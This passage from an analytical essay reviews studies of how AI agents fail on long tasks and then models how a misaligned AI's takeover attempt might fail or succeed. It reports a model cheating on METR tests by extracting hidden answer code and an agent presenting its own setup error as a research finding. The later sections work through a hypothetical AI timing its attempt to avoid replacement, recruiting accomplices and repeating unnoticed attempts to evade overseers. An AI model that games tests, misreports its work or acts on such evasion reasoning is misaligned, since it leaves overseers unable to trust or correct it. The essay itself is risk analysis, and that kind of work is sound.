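These records partly support the idea that missing knowledge dominates first attempts and execution errors dominate mature work. The Falcon 1 failures fit the first half, and the commuter accidents fit the second. But airline accidents show hardly any difference between the two types of error, and experienced doctors go wrong mainly in their reasoning. The study of mechanics suggests that a better distinction is between routine actions and unfamiliar problems. A mature field contains both, since even a doctor who has diagnosed thousands of people may still have to work out what is wrong with the next one.

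A calculation shows why the mix of failures would change as a machine matures. Suppose a new rocket depends on five untested design choices, each with a 20% chance of containing a flaw that ruins the flight. It also depends on 10,000 practised steps, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a ruinous slip. The first flight succeeds only 30% of the time. Engineers who knew about every flaw beforehand could raise this to 90%, so missing knowledge accounts for about 86% of the failures. After they fix all the flaws, the rocket still fails almost 10% of the time, and every failure is now a slip, even though technicians make slips at the same rate as before.

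If real machines behave like this, a high share of execution errors in a mature field is partly a sign that people have already removed many of the knowledge gaps. Missing facts could still do serious harm if they came back, for instance with a new engine. Execution may also be hard on a first attempt, even if few execution errors show up, because other failures happen first.

But investigators could find the same pattern even if the causes were equally common in both settings. An airliner has a crew, and investigators can compare what the crew did with what the manual required. An uncrewed rocket has no pilot to make a slip, so investigators tend to look at the design. Technicians can still make slips before launch, and SpaceX initially blamed them for the first Falcon 1 failure. The rocket fell onto a reef less than a kilometre from the launch site, so investigators could recover the parts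 around the broken nut. If it had sunk in deep water, they might well have attributed the failure to human error.

Falcon 1 is also a poor sample of new rockets, because it comes from a single company that survived its failures and was unusually willing to explain them. Companies tend to abandon designs that keep failing, so rockets that make many flights are more likely to have been good from the start. Failure rates would then fall from early flights to later ones across the industry even if nobody learned anything. Measuring learning properly would require following the same designs over time and counting the abandoned ones too.

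## How AI agents fail on long tasks

After a crash or a failed launch, investigators have to guess how a better-informed crew or engineer would have done. Researchers who study language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can test the effect of better information much more directly. They can give a model every fact it needs and a correct plan, and see whether it still fails. They can also give the same model the same task a hundred times, which would be impossible with a general in a real war.

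Many companies now use language models as agents, which work through tasks on their own by choosing actions, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things an agent needs. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, knowledge is information about the steps and how to combine them, and execution is carrying them out. An agent that books flights may have a sensible plan for comparing them and still fail in execution by misreading the departure time of the fortieth flight.

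### A running sum with the plan supplied

To isolate execution, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The named words served as the plan, and the list contained all the knowledge the model needed.

In the first experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, meaning that more than half of its attempts contained at least one mistake by then. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step, so size seems to have made them more reliable rather than more knowledgeable.

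These failures are friction for the model, since it had the facts and the right plan. They might also be a planning error by the person who gave it the job, because an ordinary computer program can add up numbers without mistakes.

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. This could have been because the record of the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained their own mistakes. To find out, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the record, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, though very large models showed almost no drop. The more errors the researchers put in, the further accuracy fell, even for the very large models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that models are trained to continue a text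 in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain another.

Reasoning before answering stopped earlier mistakes from lowering later accuracy. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason this way were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. For models that did not reason, deleting the earlier answers from the record also helped, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

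Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% so soon, because this strict measure counts an attempt as failed after its first mistake. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where an agent can repair its mistakes, because it makes new ones more likely when the agent needs to recover.

A separate experiment measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models couldn't add more than about six. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 added 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures aren't comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns. All of these models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

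### Small gains in accuracy and horizon length

Sinha and colleagues define horizon length as the number of steps at which a model's success rate drops to a chosen level, s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chain formula gives a success rate of pᴴ after H steps. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

With s at 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps. At 99.9% the horizon is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. When errors are rare, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

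A test of single steps can therefore make progress look slow when it isn't. A model has to raise its per-step accuracy from 50% to 71% to double its horizon from one step to two, but only from 99.86% to 99.93% to double it from 512 steps to 1,024. The second improvement would hardly show on a chart.

The formula also implies that the horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. The model with a horizon of 693 steps at 50% success has a horizon of 223 steps at 80% and only ten at 99%. Someone who can retry a failed task might care about the 50% horizon, but the 99% horizon would matter more if there were only one chance.

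Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no self-correction, and their own experiments contradict the first assumption. The formula helps explain why small improvements matter, but it does not reliably predict how a particular agent will perform.

### Hard steps and recovery

Errors can also depend on which step the model has reached. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, giving them the best strategy for each puzzle but no outside tools. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a single row must change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 pieces on each side.

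In one study, models usually did best when they handled each move in a fresh conversation that contained only the current position. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini got any given move in the Tower of Hanoi wrong in at most 8% of attempts, in puzzles of up to 12 disks. Voting among several answers works well against errors like these. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a similar method to solve a version of the puzzle with about a million moves without error.

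In Checkers Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most moves but got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It typically chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical pieces when writing down the new position. Voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Suppose the model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, and voting stops when one leads by three. If the model is right 92% of the time, voting selects the wrong answer about once in 1,500 times. If it is right 40% of the time, voting selects the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to 2%.

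Length alone does not explain the results. With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces on each side, but solved the longer one with 16 in 96% of attempts. A vote among copies of one model can fail because the copies share a cause of failure. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a vote among them might work in those cases.

Pushkin and Abbé have the model look ahead when its answers disagree. It predicts the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then votes on the overlapping predictions. This works because a hard move can be easier when the model starts from an earlier position. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of one puzzle right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. On the 13-piece puzzle, o4-mini never succeeded with voting alone but succeeded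 76% of the time with looking ahead, though it produced almost five times as much text.

Agents can recover from some execution errors without new facts, but not by repeating the step that went wrong. A real agent may not get the chance to look ahead or try again if its first action has deleted a file.

### When agents have to make the plan

Experiments that give agents a plan can't reveal planning errors. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and lengthened the tasks in stages. The agents used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success rates usually fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply, but the task length at which the sharp drop came varied widely between settings.

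Wang and colleagues sort the failures into seven types, which can overlap. They do not make the classification in the right-hand column.

| Type of failure | An example from their list | Nearest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A robot's gripper drops a block at random and the agent does not look again | Friction |
| Instruction | Asked for lost customers, the agent uses its own definition, not the company's | Knowledge gap, if it could have asked |
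| False assumption | The agent invents a database column without checking that it exists | Knowledge gap |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data | Planning error |
| Forgetting a constraint | Told to buy new goods only, the agent later picks a refurbished one | Friction |
| Accumulated errors | The agent treats a failed command as successful and builds on it | Friction, then poor reasoning |
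| Limited memory | Notes about who owns which files drop out of the record | Friction |

As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures became the most common failures. The memory failures resemble what James Reason calls lapses. In some cases the agent did not act on an instruction that was still in the record, just as the Welsh bus driver almost certainly knew he was driving a double-decker but did not act on that knowledge.

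This does not contradict Sinha and colleagues, who removed planning from their task on purpose, but it does show that one can't infer from the running sum that execution is the main problem in practice. The exact proportions are less reliable, because another language model assigned most of the labels. On a trial set of 40 failures, its labels agreed well with one human expert's (a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61), so the model may have matched one person's way of assigning labels.

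### Bias, variance and friction

Failures can also be sorted by whether they are consistent, regardless of their cause. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions many times and divided their error into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes between attempts.

In the simplest case, a model succeeds in a fraction q of its attempts at a task. Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and measure error as the squared distance from 1. Then

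1 − q = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q),

where the left side is the total error, the first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A model that always fails has only bias. One that succeeds half the time has an error of 0.5, made up equally of bias and variance.

Hägele and colleagues used this kind of score for programming tasks and a related probability-based score for multiple-choice questions. They report variance as a share of total error, which they call "error-incoherence". This share can be large even when there is little random error. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 50% to 90%, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but its share of total error rises from 50% to 90%.

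In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones also had a larger variance share than the shorter ones, with similar accuracy, so the pattern was not only due to harder questions needing more thought.

The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance also accounted for a smaller share of the errors as model size increased. On the hardest questions, its share tended to rise with size because bias fell faster than variance, but Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. The trend comes from a single family of models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

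Variance is close to friction because both include errors that occur on one attempt but not the next. But a model that lacks a fact may guess differently each time, so its errors show up as variance even though looking up the fact would remove them. Conversely, a model that has the right plan but always miscounts the same row of pieces has bias, although its failure is an execution error and therefore friction. Variance in these experiments also leaves out most bad luck from the outside world, because the researchers repeated the task under controlled conditions and varied mainly the model's own output. To measure how much of a model's variance is friction, researchers would have to supply the missing facts and see how much variance remains.

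Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number but doesn't change bias. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't return to the starting point after each action. They also chose tasks whose training goals they thought matched what people wanted, so their results provide little evidence about consistent errors caused by training a system towards the wrong goal.

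### How reliable agents are at real work

More recent models can complete much longer tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a task by how long it takes a human expert, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that length as about five hours of software work for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to make the model fail.

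In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

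Cheating makes these measurements harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends heavily on how one counts these attempts. The model carried out the wrong approach competently, so they are not execution errors.

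OpenAI has figures from its own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish a task without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents failed at a constant rate per hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The October figure for the longer tasks would be about 21%, but it was 35%. The most likely reason for the gap is that tasks differ in kind as well as length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An agent that gets through the first four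 hours of a task is more likely to be working on an easier kind of task.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the length of task that agents can complete with 80% success is 33 times higher in estimates based on METR's tests than in OpenAI's internal figures. The METR-based estimates are partly extrapolated from other benchmarks, so the exact ratio means little. But agents plausibly do much worse on ordinary research work, where instructions are vaguer and nobody has written an automatic check for the right answer.

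The research group Epoch AI tested the quality of such work by giving models tasks from its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. The wrong limit might have been a slip, but the conclusion was a mistake in reasoning, because GPT-6 Astra's own results contained evidence that the setup was faulty.

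The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. They seem to have had more trouble deciding well what to do than doing it. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

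### Teams of agents

A second agent might catch such mistakes, but it can also make the first one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examined why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, and attributed much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

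Adding a second agent to check for faults can reduce the share caught if each agent relies on the other. Suppose one agent working alone catches 90% of faults, but two agents working together catch only 60% each because each leaves the rest to the other. Even if their misses are independent, the two together catch 84%, less than one agent alone.

Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did. Both remedies made it clear who had to act on a problem, without adding any new facts about the task.

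Interacting agents can also create faults that no single agent would have. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which people got two agents to relay messages to each other, and the agents kept going indefinitely because neither had a rule for stopping. Each message was harmless by itself, like most of the individual faults at Three Mile Island.

### How much capability has reduced execution errors

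More capable models make fewer execution errors on simple tasks. GPT-5's 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy imply about one error in 9,800 steps by the horizon formula, compared with one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that answered without reasoning failed beyond six additions, which implies at least one error in about 27 steps. That rate is more than 300 times GPT-5's, and much of the improvement came from letting models reason before answering.

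Failure rates fell less in real work, and the cause is harder to identify. If we apply the same formula to OpenAI's figures, agents' failure rate per hour of work fell by almost half between March and October in both length bands. That rate counts failures of every kind, including bad plans and missing facts. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not account for all of the fall.

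A lower error rate does not necessarily mean fewer failed tasks. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per step and people respond by giving it tasks ten times as long, it will fail about as often as the old one.

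## Which failures a misaligned AI would face

People usually decide how long a task to give an agent. A misaligned AI with its own plan could choose a shorter one, or wait until it was more reliable. But anyone who discovered the plan would try to stop it, and agents doing ordinary tasks such as booking flights seldom face that kind of opposition. Nobody has yet seen an AI make a serious attempt to take power from people, so there are no records to study, as there are for crashes and failed launches. The debate about whether such an attempt would succeed relies mostly on arguments and comparisons with human planners.

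### Elkus on unreliable accomplices

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus complains that in stories about AI takeover, only humans run into friction. He starts with a scenario from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, in which an AI has no body and depends on people for every physical action. It persuades, bribes and blackmails them, and enough of them do what it wants.

Elkus compares this AI with Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret. Putin relied on informants, spies and senior officers, who told their superiors what they wanted to hear. He therefore went to war badly mistaken about whether the Ukrainians would fight. According to Elkus, nobody had the power to contradict him.

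People also cheat the software meant to manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to push up the prices set by the companies' software, and fake users produce a good deal of the traffic that websites measure. An AI that studied people through such data would be learning partly from fake behavior, some of it generated by other AI systems.

Elkus uses "friction" in Clausewitz's wide sense, and the Putin example is mostly about missing knowledge. Many Ukrainians could have said beforehand that they would fight, and Putin might have planned differently if he had heard them. An AI that compared thousands of reports might also catch liars an isolated ruler would believe. The drivers are a better example of friction in the narrow sense, because they worked out how to beat the software only after it was running.

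Elkus's other main example is the Covid-19 pandemic. Public health agencies, universities and charities could together process an enormous amount of information, but they still failed to get Americans to wear masks. He thinks taking over the world would be far harder. However, the health agencies needed almost everybody to cooperate, whereas an AI might need only a few people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw nearly the opposite lesson from the pandemic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, they suggest that people may respond to a clear warning about AI as badly as they responded to Covid. They point out that research to make viruses more dangerous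 largely continued after the pandemic, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause.

Both could be right. If people are hard to organise, an AI will struggle to organise its helpers and governments will struggle to organise a defence. Watts holds that the difference between two sides' friction matters more than the amount either side suffers, and this seems to apply here. Elkus concedes that the difficulties he describes do not "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios.

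### How a capable planner might reduce friction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that would avoid many of these difficulties by planning well. According to Holden Karnofsky's summary in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes), this AI would make better plans than humans could imagine and would not try any takeover that humans might detect and stop.

One way to do that is to keep the plan simple. If each step is 99% reliable, cutting a plan from 100 steps to ten raises its chance of success from 37% to 90%. But the planner does not fully control the number of steps, because every countermeasure that people take may add more.

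An AI could also act through software, which avoids physical problems such as lame horses and muddy roads. Ritchie quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that hackers and scammers have already stolen huge sums and broken into important systems entirely over the internet. These cases show that such crimes can succeed, but to estimate the odds we would also need to count the failed attempts.

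An AI could use copies of itself as spares, and it can probably make them more easily than a navy can find another helicopter. Copies would protect it well against a broken computer but much less against its own misjudgments, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

A plan can also change as events unfold. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that people deal with the weather partly by adapting to whatever comes. Compagnoni (2023) takes this idea furthest in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, arguing that a superintelligence would in theory suffer almost no friction because it would adjust to events immediately and never let up. Compagnoni accepts that perfect knowledge is impossible, because small mismatches between a model and reality can grow, but still concludes that a superintelligence would suffer no friction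 compared with humans.

That conclusion is too strong, because better knowledge does not stop every breakdown or slip. Speed helps with recovery, but correcting a plan can also make its result harder to predict. Watts describes a simple computer model of a battle, built by three researchers at the RAND Corporation, that shows this effect. Each side called in reinforcements when its losses or the ratio between the forces crossed a threshold. With 500 Blue troops, Red won with as few as 884 troops and lost with as many as 1,623, and the winner changed several times in between.

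When the researchers fixed the reinforcements in advance, the erratic results generally disappeared. They were reluctant to apply this finding to real battles, and a clever commander would do more than follow thresholds. An inflexible plan can also lose predictably. Still, an AI that relied on adjusting its plan against opponents who were adjusting theirs might not be able to predict the outcome.

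The AI could wait for better odds, but its developers might replace it or discover its aims in the meantime. Suppose it has an 80% chance of success now and would have a 95% chance next year. If the risk of replacement or discovery is 10%, waiting gives it an overall chance of 85.5%, so it does better to wait. If that risk is 20%, waiting gives it only a 76% chance, so it does better to act now and accept a 20% chance of failure. Even an AI that calculated perfectly might therefore make attempts that people could stop.

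Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says that one of the questions the book leaves open is whether a misaligned AI would succeed. That seems fair, because although there are good reasons to think that a very capable AI could reduce each kind of friction, nobody has shown how much would remain once people began to resist.

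### The eight sources of friction

Watts compiled his list with human armies in mind. If the planner is an AI, some of the eight sources go and others change:

| Source in Watts's list | When the planner is an AI |
|---|---|
| Danger | Drops out for the AI, but not for people who help it |
| Physical exertion | Drops out, again except for its helpers |
| Uncertain and imperfect information | Remains, though an AI can read more reports |
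| Resistance within one's own forces | Changes form |
| Chance events | Remain |
| Physical and political limits on force | Remain, especially while people supply the hardware |
| Interaction with the enemy | Remains |
| Disconnect between ends and means | Depends on how well the AI reasons |

Fear may still affect an AI. Compagnoni speculates that a conscious AI might value itself so highly that it would treat any human activity as hostile and live in permanent "AI-fear". Even if an AI felt nothing, the prospect of being replaced could push it to act too early. Some models also show a rough equivalent of fatigue, becoming less accurate over a long task as their own mistakes pile up in the record.

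Watts argues that friction will persist because at least one of its roots lies "not in the weapons we wield but in ourselves". Part of that argument would not apply to an AI that needed no human helpers. But the AI would still face the other two roots, scattered information and the growth of small differences. It would also face breakdowns like the cracked nut that disabled Helicopter 2 on the way to Tehran, which would have stopped an AI pilot too.

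Of the sources of friction, internal resistance changes the most for an AI. An AI working through people has Putin's problem. One working through other AI systems has a version of its developers' problem, since, as Elkus remarks, people cannot guarantee that even the machines they design will behave as they wish. An AI that built helpers, or a more capable successor, would need to be sure that they shared its goals. Exact copies might be easier to trust, but even they could act in conflicting ways if they had seen different information. The technology itself also adds friction, and Carlson and Gurantz list reliance on complex technology as one of the four main sources of friction in military space operations.

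The physical limits depend on how long an AI needs people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one with its own factories, mines, chip plants and robots. If a plague killed every human, such a population could repair itself and keep growing. Until then, an AI that defeated its opponents would still depend on people to keep its computers running.

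An AI may find it harder to foresee an opponent's reactions than a human general would, because the general has the same kind of mind as the enemy. Compagnoni notes that people and AI systems might not agree on what counts as a violent act. An AI trained on a vast amount of human writing may still understand people quite well, but it would have to find out whether it does.

### What an AI would need to observe

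A capable AI could fill some gaps in its knowledge by reasoning alone. It could notice that two reports contradict each other, or work out that two parts of a plan would interfere, as SpaceX's engineers might have done before the second Falcon 1 flight. Other gaps would remain however long it thought, because no AI has a record of attempts like its own.

A misaligned AI may not know how likely its plan is to fail. It can look up how often it fails at ordinary work, just as a convoy planner can look up how often lorries break down. But agents' success rates differ widely even between kinds of ordinary research task, so its record may be a poor guide to how it would do when people are trying to stop it. Even in a realistic trial, it would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

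A misaligned AI would also lack facts that people hide, including what defences they have and whether a situation is real or a test. It could guess at these facts by reasoning, but reasoning alone could not confirm the guesses. Governments, companies and the AI's own helpers would not fully decide how to react until something happened. History offers some guidance about how people respond to threats, but none of those threats was an AI.

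People disagree more about whether an untried technology would work. Yudkowsky describes a scenario where an AI wins by inventing one. The online essay *Contra EY* breaks this scenario into engineering steps and asks whether an AI could complete them without trial and error. A commenter on another post, *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, suspects that existing data already contain the know-how for many things humans have never done, so that an AI might need few or no new experiments.

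Yudkowsky mentions that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that they mostly stopped raising this objection after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so. This is a good warning against assuming that a problem needs new experiments. But AlphaFold 2 saved people from making new observations because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

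Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplements, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, says that scientists have predicted many inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them. People can evidently reason far beyond what they have tried. The long waits also suggest that building an invention was often harder than thinking of it, although a superintelligence might shorten the delays a great deal. People can also learn things from using an invention that its designers never considered. Watts reports, for example, that the Israeli army benefited most from its early drones by using them to track its own forces, not to find targets.

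Many of these observations could expose the AI. A general who sends a patrol to the ridge also risks alerting the enemy, but the enemy already knows there is a war, while the people overseeing the AI may not yet know that it is working against them.

### Repeated attempts

An AI that failed without anyone noticing could try again. Suppose each try has probability s of succeeding, v of failing visibly, and 1 − s − v of failing unnoticed. Suppose also that people prevent any further tries after a visible failure.

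The AI succeeds on its first try with chance s. To succeed on its second, it must first fail unnoticed, which gives (1 − s − v)s, and for the third the chance is (1 − s − v)²s. The sum of this series is

s + (1 − s − v)s + (1 − s − v)²s + … = s/(s + v).

If s is 5% and v is 15%, the AI has a 25% chance of succeeding before it is exposed, and the process takes five tries on average. Someone who looked at only one try would put the danger at 5%. Unnoticed failures prolong the process but don't change the AI's overall chance of success, which depends only on the ratio of s to v. That chance would fall to 10% if people noticed 45% of tries and rise to 83% if they noticed only 1%.

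We can apply the same formula to Elkus's point about accomplices. Suppose that each person the AI approaches has a 10% chance of helping and a 5% chance of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. The AI finds one helper before anyone reports it 67% of the time. If it needs five helpers, it has to manage this five times in a row, which happens only 13% of the time. (Helpers might also change their minds later.)

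These calculations assume that the AI learns nothing from failure. That is reasonable if the failures are pure chance, since a computer breaking down last night is almost no evidence about whether one will tonight, but it is wrong if the failures come from a knowledge gap. Suppose exactly one of 20 ways to carry out the plan works, and people notice a wrong choice about 16% of the time. The first try still has a 5% chance of success and a 15% chance of visible failure. But the AI can rule out each way that fails, which raises its overall chance of success from 25% to 31%.

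The AI would benefit more from failures that revealed more. If each unnoticed failure doubled the next try's chance of success, up to 80%, and v stayed at 15%, the AI would succeed 55% of the time. Extra intelligence would matter most here, because a better reasoner can learn more from the same failure.

People can learn too, even from attempts they did not recognise at the time. If they change their defences for an unrelated reason, the AI's list of what does not work goes out of date. An AI that chose carefully when to act would not try again when v was high, so the formula fits an AI that keeps trying better than one that waits.

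### Which failures people would notice and understand

Whether people notice a failure depends largely on how far the plan has got. A missing fact may stop a plan at its first step, when an AI tries something that turns out to be impossible and nothing happens. Breakdowns and slips can occur at any step, including late ones, after earlier steps have left traces. So failures caused by friction may be easier to notice on average. There are plenty of exceptions, such as the raid on Son Tay, where the troops discovered the missing fact only after landing at the camp.

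Failures caused by missing knowledge are probably easier to understand because they repeat. An AI with a false belief will tend to make the same mistake whenever developers put it in the same situation. But if it makes a slip only once in 1,000 runs, developers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that slip again.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could understand either kind well enough. They compare AI companies with NASA, which lost three astronauts on 27 January 1967 when a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 cabin during a rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky cooling pipe, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that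 when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated. With an AI model, researchers can change one condition at a time and observe the effect, as Sinha and colleagues did when they put false answers into a model's record. NASA could not rerun the Apollo 1 fire with the same crew. These experiments show which conditions lead to a failure, but they may not show what the AI was trying to do.

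The AI's aim matters more than the immediate cause. An agent that deletes a backup by mistake leaves much the same evidence as one that deletes it on purpose. An attempt that fails because the AI misunderstood something basic may also look too silly to worry about. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may dismiss the first warning because the danger is not yet real, and later warnings because they remember the first as foolish. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer widely ridiculed for his claims about the company's LaMDA chatbot.

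In the formula for repeated attempts, a visible failure that people dismiss counts as unnoticed. If people dismissed two out of three visible failures, 5% of attempts would end in exposure instead of 15%, and the AI's chance of success would double to 50%.

Developers who see an agent fail at a task will naturally try to make it better informed and more reliable. If the agent was pursuing a goal of its own and they don't recognise this, they may fix the mistake that stopped it and leave the goal in place.

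### Today's agents and a superintelligence

Today's agents are much better at well-defined tasks than at deciding what to do, so a misaligned agent's attempt would probably fail through bad planning before bad luck mattered much. It would probably also be easy to detect. If people have a 30% chance of noticing each attempt, they have a 97% chance of noticing at least one of ten.

The first AI to try might also be an unusually poor judge of its chances. Suppose 100 misaligned systems are waiting for the right moment, and each has a 1% chance of badly overestimating itself. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does so, and it could act long before the others were ready. Copies of one model would be more likely to misjudge together or not at all.

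Yudkowsky and Soares accept that less capable systems might cause visible disasters, but they doubt people would learn the right lesson. If a terrorist used an AI to start a pandemic, for example, AI companies might argue that the real danger was misuse and that the remedy was a more capable AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares also state that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", and they think an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes.

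A superintelligence might well avoid clumsy mistakes, but a plan can also fail because of bad luck or an opponent's unexpected decision. If "superintelligence" means an AI that cannot lose, then it gives no warnings, but we can't learn from that definition whether anyone could build one. Under Heninger and Johnson's definition, a superintelligence is subject to physical limits and could still fail.

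A superintelligence that had filled most of its knowledge gaps would fail mainly because of friction, so its failures would probably look quite different from those of today's agents. People might find a competent plan that had worked for many steps before breaking down. Such a failure would be much harder to dismiss as a glitch, but people might also have much less time to respond by then.
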